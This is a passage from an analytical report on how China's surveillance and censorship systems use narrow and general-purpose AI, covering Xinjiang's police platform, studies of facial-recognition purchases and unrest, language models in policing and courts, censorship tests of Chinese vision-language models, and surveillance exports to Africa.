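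Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reconstructs much of how the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police surveillance system in Xinjiang, works from a copy of the mobile app that officials carry. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, examined the code of a version from November 2017 and recreated many of the app's screens. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers. They could see which facts officials had to enter, which alerts officials received and which answers officials could choose, but they could not inspect the central system that generated the alerts.

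Some of the data came from machines. Cameras and checkpoints recorded people's movements, and "wifi sniffers" picked up the identifying numbers of nearby phones and computers. Petrol stations read number plates and required drivers to swipe their identity cards. The platform also seems to have used data on electricity use and parcel deliveries.

Officials supplied much of the rest by hand, questioning people at home, on the street and in "political education" camps, which by credible estimates held up to a million people. The app had fields for height, blood type, religious and political status, travel abroad and car colour. The platform could link these records by national identity number, which does not require AI.

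The alerts were mostly about ordinary behaviour:

| What raised the alert | Data behind it | What the official then did |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use | Meter readings | Chose a reason from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation, farming or "no explanation" |
| A driver who was not the car's registered owner | Number plates and identity cards at petrol stations | Recorded the reason and whether it seemed suspicious |
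| A phone, identity card or vehicle that had gone "off-grid" | Its last recorded location or use | Found out why, for example whether the car was under repair or its owner had left Xinjiang |
| Someone abroad "for too long" | Travel records | Questioned the person or their relatives and logged their foreign contacts |
| Someone living outside their registered area | Records of movement | Asked why they had moved and recorded who was with them |
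| A listed person at a checkpoint | Identity card, phone identifier or face | Collected information, held the person for questioning or arrested them at once |

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform appeared to run on simple conditional rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. A programmer could write most of the rules in the table without any training data. The electricity rule may be an exception, because "unusual" use could mean use above a fixed limit or use that differs from what a trained model predicted for that household. CETC, the state-owned military contractor behind the platform, had announced in 2016 that it would build a system to predict terrorism from people's everyday behaviour. The app suggests something simpler, but the central system may have used more advanced analysis that was not visible on officials' phones.

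Human Rights Watch could identify machine learning mainly where cameras turned faces and number plates into records. Even there, it was often one of several ways to identify someone. A checkpoint could also recognise a person from an identity card or a phone. The app's own facial recognition compared a face with the photograph on an identity document. Because that is a single comparison, false alerts are rare.

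People did the rest of the work. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit and watch residents. They had to respond to the platform's alerts, and the app scored them on their performance. One official lamented that colleagues had worked until their eyes were "so tired and reddened". Neglecting this work was dangerous because the authorities were detaining officials they considered disloyal.

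Even simple technology could have severe consequences for residents. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. A woman living abroad told Human Rights Watch that officials found WhatsApp on her husband's phone during a visit to Xinjiang and soon afterwards took him to a camp. Police released another man, Alim, after several weeks in detention. About a week later, an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police advised him to stay away from public places.

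This changes how much accuracy matters. A police force that has to justify each arrest in court needs good predictions. The Xinjiang authorities had plenty of investigators and no independent courts, and official documents told them that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". They could therefore use a crude rule that flagged thousands of harmless people, whether or not officials then reviewed the cases. Better models would have reduced the work, but the repression did not require them.

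Human Rights Watch found that Xinjiang's basic designs resembled those of police systems elsewhere in China, and ChinaFile's notices support this. But other provinces lacked Xinjiang's dense checkpoints, and its platform may not have been connected to theirs. When someone went off-grid, one answer officials could select was that the person had left Xinjiang, which a national system would presumably have shown already.

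### Social credit

China's national social credit system is mainly a collection of government records and blacklists, covering companies as well as individuals. It does not give each citizen a score, although foreign accounts often describe it as an AI that watches and scores everyone. The best-known list, run by the Supreme People's Court, names people who fail to obey court judgments, such as orders to repay a debt. People on it cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets.

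In a few cities, officials have tried adding or deducting points for residents according to published rules. These schemes can be intrusive and unfair, but a clerk and a database are enough to run them. Local agencies may use AI in parts of the process, but the central functions don't depend on it. The daily risk scores that the two Gansu counties wanted are closer to the popular image, but they were part of police surveillance.

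### Did buying facial recognition reduce unrest?

Procurement notices show what police wanted from surveillance technology, but not whether it helped them. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure whether it did in *AI-tocracy*. They collected 9,267 events of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They also matched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 against 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies.

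The companies include camera makers, such as Hikvision, and AI units of large technology companies, such as Baidu. A contract could cover a face matcher, data processing or a whole platform. The study is therefore about purchases from the facial recognition industry and can't isolate the effect of the recognition model.

To estimate how police respond to unrest, Beraja and colleagues compared prefectures, the level of government below provinces, over time:

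$$AI_{i,t+1} = \beta\,U_{i,t} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

- $AI_{i,t+1}$ is the public security purchases of facial recognition in prefecture $i$ in the quarter after $t$.
- $U_{i,t}$ is the amount of unrest there in quarter $t$, and $\beta$ is the effect of interest.
- $\alpha_t$ removes anything that affected all of China in that quarter, and $\gamma_i$ removes permanent differences between prefectures.
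- $\delta_t X_i$ allows for local conditions, such as income and population, whose influence may change over time.
- $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is everything else.

When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations the next quarter. Based on the study's summary figures, that is roughly 18 more events and 0.7 more contracts. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more just after it, which suggests that police were reacting to the unrest.

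Something else, such as a local economic shock, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers also used the weather. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but there is no obvious reason it would change the police's software budget three months later. Weather matters little when nobody is planning to protest, so they combined it with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. They used a statistical procedure called LASSO to choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. They then looked at how purchases followed the part of unrest that these predictors explained.

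This method gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38, but it splits the data at random, and the main result comes from a single split. Across 100 splits the median was 0.24, much closer to the simpler estimate, so 0.20 to 0.25 seems safer. The method also assumes that the weather pattern affects purchases only through unrest. A flood might also affect them through local budgets or the economy, though adjusting for income and government revenue barely changed the results.

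The effect of the purchases on later unrest is harder to measure, because police buy most where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where police had already bought more AI:

$$U_{i,t} = \beta_1 S_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 W_{i,t} + \beta_3\,(W_{i,t} \times S_{i,t-1}) + \text{controls}$$

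Here $S_{i,t-1}$ is the stock of public security AI that the prefecture had bought by the previous quarter, and $W_{i,t}$ is how far the weather favoured unrest. A negative $\beta_3$ means the AI weakened the effect of the weather. In the main version, $\beta_2$ was 0.92 and $\beta_3$ was −0.23. When the weather was one standard deviation more favourable to unrest, unrest rose by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock of AI, but by 0.69, about a quarter less, in one whose stock was one standard deviation larger. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, while cameras alone had no clear effect.

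This is decent evidence that the technology helped police contain flare-ups. It is weaker evidence that it made places calmer in general, because a larger stock made almost no difference in quarters with average weather ($\beta_1$ was only −0.008). The estimate of $\beta_3$ is also imprecise. It was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of the four versions, and only at the 10% level in the other two.

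The amount of AI each prefecture had was not random, although the weather may be close to it. A prefecture that bought facial recognition might also have recruited informants or improved its command centre. Some checks make this less likely to explain the whole result. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, and controlling for past police hiring barely changed the estimate. But these checks can't rule out that the result came from a wider police crackdown that included AI.

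The unrest data have limits too. GDELT counts what news outlets report, and only about a quarter of the events are protests. The rest are demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues found similar patterns for all three types. They also found similar event counts from Radio Free Asia, so censorship probably does not explain the result. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

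### What the companies gained

Beraja and colleagues also studied the companies that won the contracts, focusing on those whose first public security contract came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these companies registered about 10 more software products than would otherwise have been expected, an increase of 48.6%. Roughly five were for commercial customers and three or four for government. The companies' output had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts.

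The police contractors produced nearly 10 more products than companies that won contracts from other public bodies in tense places, which suggests that the effect didn't come simply from winning a government contract in such a place. Adjusting for company size and contract value cut the difference to about four, with a margin of error that includes zero. The researchers consider that adjustment too strict because money is one way a contract helps a company innovate. Their count also gives minor and major products equal weight, and their software for sorting products by customer was right only 72% of the time, so the division between commercial and government products is approximate.

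Police contractors were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies with other public contracts. This is odd because only 1% of companies that won a police contract after unrest had exported anything. The likely explanation is that the calculation gave more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, so a few large groups may account for much of the result.

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) argued that police contracts give companies both money and data they could not easily get elsewhere, such as street video showing the same faces from many angles. To test this, they compared contracts from prefectures with many high-resolution cameras per person to contracts from prefectures with few. Because both groups of companies worked for the police, the comparison controls for many of the advantages that any police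 contract brings.

Over three years, the contracts in camera-rich places led to about 1.9 more commercial products, a rise of 20.2%, and 2.9 more government products, a rise of 51.9%. The companies that won them were older and had more capital, but the two groups' output had followed similar paths beforehand, and adjusting for such differences did not change the result much. The main weakness is that the researchers could not see which data each company received and had to infer it from the number of cameras. The finding still fits how face matchers learn, since training them requires many pictures of the same people.

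Together the two studies suggest that police surveillance helped pay for narrow AI and supply its training data. They can't show whether this held back other kinds of AI, because they followed only facial recognition companies.

### What this means for the first premise

Premise 1, that the AI behind state surveillance is mostly narrow, holds for this period. Nothing the Chinese systems are documented as doing required a general-purpose model. The largest uncertainty is whether the central system in Xinjiang used machine learning to predict who was a threat, but a model trained only for that prediction would also be narrow.

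These platforms seem to have relied on AI less than one might assume. An identity number could link a man to his car, phone and relatives, and a one-line rule could send an official to his door. The official still had to ask the questions, read the answers and decide whether they sounded suspicious. Facial recognition did save some police labour. Beraja and colleagues found that a year after buying it, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Part of the work moved from the street to the office, where officers still had to interpret the results.

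## Language and vision-language models in Chinese policing and censorship

The older platforms let police search by face, number plate or identity number. If a witness remembered only a woman in a red hat, somebody had to watch the footage. Vision-language models let police search for her by typing a description, and Chinese police forces have started buying equipment that includes them. Language models have also reached police command centres, prosecutors' offices and the companies that censor the Chinese internet.

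### Searching video with a sentence

The standard design has two networks, one that turns a picture into an embedding and one that turns text into an embedding of the same length. Developers train them together on captioned pictures until a picture and a sentence describing it have similar embeddings. CLIP, a general vision model that developers have fine-tuned to match faces, was trained this way on 400 million captioned pictures.

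During training, the software takes a batch of $N$ pictures with their $N$ captions and compares every picture with every caption. The loss is small when each picture is closest to its own caption:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\cos(u_i,v_j)/\tau\big)}$$

- $u_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$, and $v_i$ is the embedding of its caption.
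- $v_j$ runs over all the captions in the batch, including the right one.
- $\tau$ is the temperature, a small positive number. Lowering it makes the loss react more sharply to small differences in similarity.

A second loss of the same form does the reverse and matches each caption to its picture.

Suppose a batch has three captions, one of which belongs to a photograph of a woman in a red hat. The photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 with the other two. If $\tau$ is 0.05, the three terms are $e^6$, $e^4$ and $e^2$, or about 403, 55 and 7. The correct caption's term is 87% of the total, which gives a loss of 0.14. Further training pushes the correct caption's share towards 100%.

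This is nearly the formula for training a face matcher, except that captions replace the people's centres, $1/\tau$ replaces $s$, and there is no margin. The resulting models differ so much because the labels in a face collection only identify people, whereas captions mention hats, dogs, weather and anything else people write about pictures.

The software makes a camera network searchable by computing embeddings for frames, or for the people and vehicles in them, and storing each one with its time and place. When an officer types a description, the text network computes an embedding for it, and the software ranks the stored pictures by how similar their embeddings are to that one. Comparing a description with a million pictures, at 512 numbers per embedding, takes about half a billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in under a second.

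A narrow detector can find only the attributes on a fixed list. If the list includes "woman", "hat" and "red top", an officer can search for any combination of these, but not for a red hat. To add "red hat", developers would have to label pictures of red hats and of hats in other colours, retrain the model, test it, install it on the cameras, and run it over any old footage the police wanted to search. With a shared embedding space, the officer can search last week's footage by typing a new sentence, without anyone retraining the model or processing the footage again.

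The search always ranks some result first, even if no woman in a red hat passed any camera. Models of this type also tend to confuse which colour belongs to which object, so a woman in a red coat and a black hat may rank highly. The search finds people who fit a description but does not identify them, so the officer still needs a face matcher, or some other record, to learn who the woman is.

### What the police have ordered

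Hikvision, China's largest video surveillance company, sells this kind of search. The red hat example comes from Olcott (2026), *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, the Financial Times investigation that The Decoder summarised. The investigation drew on procurement documents and interviews with people familiar with the contracts. A Hikvision executive said the company's previous system could retrieve footage automatically only if the police already had a matching image. The newspaper attributes the change to language models built into the devices but does not describe their design. Hikvision may be using the two-network method, or it may have a model describe each clip in writing and then search the descriptions.

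The upgrades follow a 2024 directive from the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, who told police authorities to modernise their equipment and move towards predictive policing. Sporadic street violence had been rising. Minxin Pei, who studies Chinese surveillance at Claremont McKenna College, said the attacks showed that the system is bad at detecting the intentions of people it isn't already monitoring.

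Some of the orders are less novel than the directive suggests. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, budgeted 900,000 yuan ($132,455) for 175 high-definition cameras with software to detect abnormal behaviour and raise alarms. Chinese officials were already asking for similar alarms in the 2010s. Police in Datong wanted Hikvision cameras that could recognise a person's gender, posture and clothing. Narrow models can do all of this, so neither order is evidence of a general-purpose model.

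The same is true of much of what Hikvision and Huawei have released over the past two years. Their products are meant to raise alerts for erratic driving, growing crowds, unauthorised entry and possible suicide attempts, such as someone lingering by a bridge. A developer could train a separate model for each of these alerts, but typed search needs broad training.

The new cameras do more of the processing themselves. According to one person with direct knowledge, Hikvision's chips come from a domestic supplier, Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics. Analysing video on the device shortens the delay before an alert and reduces cloud computing costs. But a Hikvision salesperson said AI cameras could cost up to three times as much as older ones, so some authorities keep their cameras and replace the local servers that collect the footage with what the industry calls "AI PCs", which run the models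 locally.

The programme is modest so far. The Financial Times examined the budgets of 12 tenders, which ranged from just under 1 million yuan to about 10 million yuan per district. If all of China's roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts spent 10 million yuan each, the total would be about 28 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the 300 billion that analysts estimate the first generation cost. Some local governments are also short of money. Hikvision announced in 2024 that it was withdrawing from five contracts in Xinjiang, and one person familiar with the matter blamed payment problems.

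### Does it work?

There is little evidence that the new systems help police. Industry executives told Olcott that the systems had an immediate effect for forces that had already installed them, notably in Hangzhou, where Hikvision is based. "It saves a lot of time," they said. That is plausible, because searching footage by hand is slow and the underlying technique is well established. But the executives work in the industry and gave no figures for time saved, clips missed or people wrongly stopped.

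*The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies at a police equipment exhibition in Beijing in June 2026 advertised cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and core motivation. Software can estimate a pulse from tiny changes in skin colour if the light is good and the person keeps still, but there is no accepted way to read motivation from video.

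*AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, calls AI a main driver of growing safety and reports that criminal cases fell 12.8% in 2025. A national total can't separate the effect of AI from changes in the economy, policing or how police record crime. Beraja and colleagues compared prefectures that had bought different amounts of facial recognition technology, but nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for the new systems.

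### Language models in the command centre

Many Chinese cities run a "City Brain", a platform that combines data on traffic, emergency calls, rubbish collection and public order. In February 2025 Hangzhou announced that it had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that anyone can download, to its platform. ASPI found that many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year that mentioned risk assessment, dispatch and data analysis. Police in Weiyuan county, Gansu, said their platform could analyse suspects' movements and the characteristics of vehicles.

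Older software could already plot a suspect's route or look up a car. A language model is more likely to help by turning an officer's question into a database search or summarising incident reports. ASPI considers generative AI in the city brains to be at a fairly early stage. It warns that vendors and officials both have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the capabilities it describes may be marketing.

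In 2023, Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, ordered an "AI Middle Platform" to process about 2,300 video sources, and Baidu got the job. The platform's visual algorithms were to detect illegally parked vehicles and growing crowds, then send alarms to Pudong's City Brain. Despite the impressive name, this is familiar technology, and separate narrow models could do the same work.

*The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026), a study from RAND, an American research institute, helps explain why Chinese leaders want AI at this level. Rinaldi and Mei argue that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out. They call the Party's adoption of AI "a workaround, not a restructuring", and warn that it may create new vulnerabilities even though it is meant to remove old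 ones.

This fits the history of the camera networks, which local governments built separately and then struggled to connect. It also suggests why a general-purpose model might appeal to the police even if it recognises faces badly. A database can easily join two records that share an identity number. Combining a patrol officer's note, a transcript of a complaint and a hospital's incident report is much harder, and language models are good at handling such untidy text.

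But a model that summarises local reports also passes on their mistakes. If a neighbourhood official hides a protest to protect their career, a tidy summary could make the false report look more reliable to someone in the capital. Authorities in Xinjiang have trusted software too much before. Early versions of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform wrongly labelled some people as high risk, and according to ASPI, police had orders to follow it without question. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression, contrary to the common view that it is a complete solution for autocrats.

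### Patents and chatbot requests

Patent applications give some idea of what Chinese institutions hope to build next. Alex Colville of the research group China Media Project describes one from the Fujian Police Academy, published in December 2025. The proposed system would use sound sensors, cameras and official reports to detect crowds that might become a "mass incident", the official term for protests, strikes and riots. If it missed one, it would review the recordings to improve its detection. A model trained only to detect such crowds would be narrow.

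In August 2025, Guizhou Normal University proposed a much broader use, with OpenAI's GPT models as a "core reasoning tool" for predicting incidents from reports about people's personality, long-term emotional state and exposure to "negative cultural influences". A company in Shenzhen wanted to use Meta's Llama, which is free to download, to find negative sentiment on social media as part of an urban safety system. Other applicants mention Chinese models, including DeepSeek, Ernie from Baidu, and Spark from the voice-recognition company iFlyTek. Colville thinks a local model is the more likely choice, partly because sending police data to a Western one risks a leak.

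A university in Chongqing proposed a system for petitioners, people who ask the authorities to put right a wrong. Cameras and noise sensors would look for strong emotion when petitioners met officials. The system would also treat people as high risk if they:

- posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month
- had no steady job for over a year
- had no social security
- were homeless
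- reportedly had not left home for seven days or more.

Deciding whether a comment is inflammatory might require a language model, but the other items on the list need only a few lines of ordinary code, much like the rules in Xinjiang.

A patent does not show that anyone has built the system or that it can predict accurately. Colville leaves open whether the authorities will fully deploy these designs.

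OpenAI's reports on misuse of ChatGPT show what some people working on surveillance have asked a general-purpose model to do. One of them, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025), describes a case called Peer Review, in which users had ChatGPT debug code and write sales material for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", a tool for monitoring social media. OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool itself ran on its models. The same users had apparently also used, or tried to use, a model from another American company.

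OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two more cases. One user asked ChatGPT for promotional material and project plans for a "probe" that could supposedly scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content. Another asked for help writing a proposal for a model that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government body had used either tool. In separate requests, users tried to find out who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the answers.

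The requests continued into 2026. According to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), users whose vocabulary suggested links to the public security system asked ChatGPT for a concept for software that would collect posts and videos from "key persons" and send risk alerts. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not suggest how to collect it.

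These cases mostly involve paperwork and programming, so they are good evidence that people who appear to work for the Chinese state find chatbots useful in the office, but weak evidence of what the finished monitoring systems contain. OpenAI can also see only what happens on its own services, so its reports would not include a police bureau running DeepSeek on its own computers.

### Prosecutors, courts and prisons

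Shanghai's 206 System, which iFlyTek developed and the city launched in 2019, combines evidence and records from police, prosecutors and courts. It also assesses how dangerous a suspect is, to help officials decide whether to make an arrest or suspend a sentence. Two academics with access to data from 2018 to 2021 found that it used more than 50 variables, such as the severity of the alleged crime, admission of guilt, occupation, assets and credit history. The system looks like a narrow prediction model trained on past cases, and it predates the boom in language models.

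Prosecutors have since added general-purpose models. ASPI reports that in 2023 the Shanghai procuratorate, the city's prosecution service, began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents. That is far too little text to train a capable language model from scratch, so the office was almost certainly adapting existing ones. It added DeepSeek in March 2025, and the resulting system reviews evidence and recommends sentences.

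China's Supreme People's Court has said that AI will play only a supporting role in rulings, but its recommendations can still strongly influence decisions. If the Shanghai system recommends prosecution, a prosecutor who disagrees has to explain why and complete an approval form for a superior, so agreeing takes less work. Prosecutors using the 206 System gave defendants its final recommendation but not enough information about its data, model or accuracy to challenge it.

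Shenzhen introduced a similar system for judges in 2024. It covers 85 steps in a trial, from filing a case to drafting the judgment, though at first only in civil and commercial cases. In Anhui province, officials say another AI system has cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing cases by 50% to 70%, but they have not shown that the reviews are as good as before.

Prisons also use both narrow and general-purpose models. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a facial recognition roll call that flagged signs of anger. That task suits a narrow model, though the system may not actually measure anger. Fujian's prison administration said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of inmates, linking their characteristics, communications, family background and risk assessments.

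### How Chinese models censor pictures

ASPI tested whether Chinese vision-language models censor images as well as text. The researchers collected 160 pictures on 12 sensitive topics, including the Tiananmen Square massacre and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and 40 control pictures expected to be non-sensitive. They asked each model to describe every picture and explain its likely context, in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They ran each test three times.

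The four Chinese models were Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, Baidu's Ernie 4.5 VL, Zhipu's GLM 4.5V and DeepSeek VL2. The researchers compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested Qwen and GLM both through the developers' Singapore-based services and through American companies hosting the same models.

Both Qwen and GLM refused more requests on their developers' services than on American hosts. Qwen answered fewer than 30% of the requests with sensitive pictures through Alibaba's service. Through the American host, it answered 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese. GLM refused every picture of Party leaders and Uyghur protests on its developer's service, but answered almost everything on an American one. GLM's refusals therefore seem to come from a filter around the model. Qwen also has such a filter, but some of its refusals probably come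 from the trained model and would remain after someone downloaded it.

The filters were also crude. Qwen on Alibaba's service rejected 15% of requests in a control group made up mainly of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches.

When the Chinese models did answer, they often left things out. They consistently avoided terms such as "crackdown" when describing pictures related to Tiananmen. Ernie mentioned the persecution of Falun Gong, a religious movement, when asked in English about a picture of the group's 2009 protest in London, but in Simplified Chinese it warned the user to resist "the infiltration of cults".

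Comparing whole answers was less informative. The researchers turned the answers into embeddings and measured the cosine distance between them, where 0 means nearly identical. Qwen's English description of a graph of Chinese infant mortality attributed millions of deaths during the Great Leap Forward to government policies, while its Chinese description stressed famine and medical shortages. The distance between the two was only 0.08, so the measure can miss the differences that matter most politically.

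There are other reasons to treat the results with caution. The researchers told each model its name and developer, which may have made the Chinese models more careful than usual. ChatGPT often used cautious wording too, and DeepSeek VL2 was so much smaller than the others that it may have omitted information because it lacked it. But the refusals are hard to explain except as censorship, especially since Qwen refused much more often in Chinese.

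Under a 2025 Chinese national standard, a model must decline at least 95% of test questions on forbidden subjects while refusing fewer than 5% of permitted ones. Companies also sell censorship as a service. Baidu's platform uses its Ernie models to help screen text, images, audio, video and live streams, and sends borderline cases to human reviewers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute examined 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers and found that employers still asked for "political acumen" and usually offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan ($420 to $840) a month. Many of the jobs involved reporting the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it.

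### Monitoring Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages

Chinese language models are much weaker in the country's minority languages. By official count, China has about 12 million Uyghurs, roughly 6 million each of Tibetans and Mongolians, and 1.7 million ethnic Koreans. Some members of each group can't speak or read its language, so each language has even fewer users. These markets are too small for companies to spend much on advanced models, so the state is paying.

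In 2023 the education ministry set up a national laboratory for this work at Minzu University in Beijing. ASPI found that the laboratory develops language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and that analysing public opinion with them is one of its main research areas. The laboratory wants to build a "prevention and control platform" that would track topics and sentiment across text, pictures and video and issue warnings. On its website, it justifies this as a way to maintain national stability and ethnic unity.

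A law on ethnic unity, in force since mid-2026, gives the authorities a new reason to want such tools. It makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents from instilling ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI can realistically supply the labour to enforce such a broad law. The authorities may hope to use AI this way, but the tools aren't ready. ASPI found that the government was still developing these systems and, in some cases, testing them. Chinese companies were still hiring people who could read Uyghur and Tibetan to censor posts.

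A general-purpose model would be better than earlier surveillance software at following a sarcastic remark in a voice message, or connecting a Uyghur post with a Chinese one on the same subject. A keyword filter can find a banned word in Tibetan, but it can't easily do either of these.

### Sorting the uses

These examples fall into four classes. Some organisations use a general model as it is, and some adapt one to a particular job. Others run a small model on or near the camera. The rest use narrow models or ordinary rules under a newer-sounding label. Because few vendors publish technical details, several classifications below are judgements.

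| Use | Most likely class | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting plans and sales material for monitoring tools | General model used as it is | OpenAI saw the requests |
| DeepSeek in police platforms | General model used as it is, probably connected to police databases | Police and city announcements |
| Sentencing recommendations in Shanghai | General model adapted to one job | Official accounts |
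| Opinion monitoring in minority languages | General model adapted to one job | Laboratory's stated aims, some testing |
| Large-scale content screening | General model adapted to one job, alongside narrow filters and human reviewers | Company descriptions and job advertisements |
| Typed video search | Small model on the camera or a local server | Products on sale, executives' accounts |
| Alarms for crowds and parking, recognition of clothing | Narrow model under a new label | Procurement documents |
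| Danger assessments in the 206 System | Narrow model under a new label | Academics with access to the system |
| Risk scores for petitioners | Mostly fixed rules, with some narrow models | Patent application |

Typed video search is the most awkward case because it may be general-purpose yet need far less computing power than a leading chatbot. Hikvision's model is general-purpose under Wang and colleagues' definition if it learned from broad data and can search for almost anything an officer types, even if it runs on a cheap chip inside a camera.

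### How much of the first premise survives

Premise 1, that the AI behind state surveillance is mostly narrow, still holds for identifying people from video. There is no evidence in the tenders, patents or OpenAI cases that a language model has replaced face matching or plate reading software. Without general-purpose models, Chinese police would lose typed search and a useful office assistant, but they could still follow a known person across a city.

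The premise that surveillance AI is mostly narrow is much weaker for monitoring what people say. General-purpose models do best at reading posts, interpreting pictures and summarising reports, and Chinese companies are already using them to censor at scale. Older filters and human reviewers could do some of this work, but they are slower and miss more context. AI for online censorship is probably no longer mostly narrow.

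The human jobs that language models can take over matter more than the number of models in use. A city might have thousands of narrow models on its cameras and only one language model in its command centre. But language models could do part of the reading and judging that officials in Xinjiang did themselves, and for far more people than those officials could visit. There is no good evidence that Chinese police have yet handed over those decisions on a large scale, but the 2024 directive and the patents suggest they are moving towards doing so.

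## China's exports of surveillance AI and their effects abroad

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, began marketing "Safe City" surveillance systems to foreign governments in 2010, while China was still building its own camera networks. By 2019 it had installed them in 700 cities across more than 100 countries, according to Carter and Carter in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*. Its rival ZTE had reached 160 cities in 45 countries. The buyers include democracies and dictatorships, and researchers disagree about whether the equipment makes governments more repressive or sells well to already repressive governments.

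### What a safe-city contract buys

"Safe city" is a sales term, and what it covers varies from deal to deal. In *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted any agreement that used the term or included something from Huawei's own list of safe-city products. The list includes command centres, ordinary cameras, and software for recognising faces and number plates, detecting abandoned objects, and monitoring crowds or social media. An agreement might cover anything from a single neighbourhood to a whole country.

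Prices vary just as widely. Huawei planned to charge Mandalay, Myanmar's second-largest city, about $1.24 million for recording equipment, software, installation and technical support, according to The Irrawaddy, a Burmese news outlet. Mauritius expects to pay about $455 million over 20 years. Kasenally, writing for the Hoover Institution, objects that the public will repay a loan from the Export-Import Bank of China for a system it never had a chance to discuss.

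Britain's Institute of Development Studies found that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion on Chinese surveillance systems, IPS reported in *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria spent the most. *Invasive Surveillance Tech Violates Africans Freedoms* (2026), in ADF Magazine, which is published by the US military's Africa Command, reports that Nigeria spent $470 million on 10,000 smart cameras. That is $47,000 a camera, so unless prices were badly inflated, most of the money must have paid for networks, control rooms, software and training. Citing the same study, ADF Magazine reports that Chinese banks provide much of the credit, on condition that the borrower buys Chinese technology and services.

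Some governments publicise their surveillance purchases. In February 2017, during a conflict in Cameroon's English-speaking regions, the front page of the state newspaper announced a Huawei contract for 1,500 cameras, 2,000 portable listening devices and nine command centres.

African leaders also choose Chinese suppliers because their products are available and affordable and seem to address local security threats, according to DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023). Kenya's system connected 1,800 high-definition cameras in Nairobi in 2014 and included a national command centre to support more than 9,000 police officers. Huawei says crime fell by 46% the next year in the areas the system covered. But the benefits are hard to establish from the available data, according to EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*,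 and a seller's before-and-after figure would be weak evidence even if it were accurate.

### Uganda, from contract to arrests

Uganda bought a $126 million camera system from Huawei that police said would cut violent crime, according to Reuters' *Uganda's cash-strapped cops spend $126 million on CCTV from Huawei* (2019). President Yoweri Museveni called the cameras "eyes, ears and a nose" for fighting street crime in Kampala, the capital. Opposition activists told CBS News, in *Chinese facial recognition tech installed in nations vulnerable to abuse*, that the real aim was to deter protesters.

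In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officials break into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a popular musician turned opposition politician. Police then swarmed a concert where opposition figures were due to make surprise speeches, and arrested Wine and dozens of supporters, according to BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). The Journal found no evidence that Huawei executives in China knew what the technicians had done. The case shows that a supplier's technicians can help a security service, but it did not involve facial recognition.

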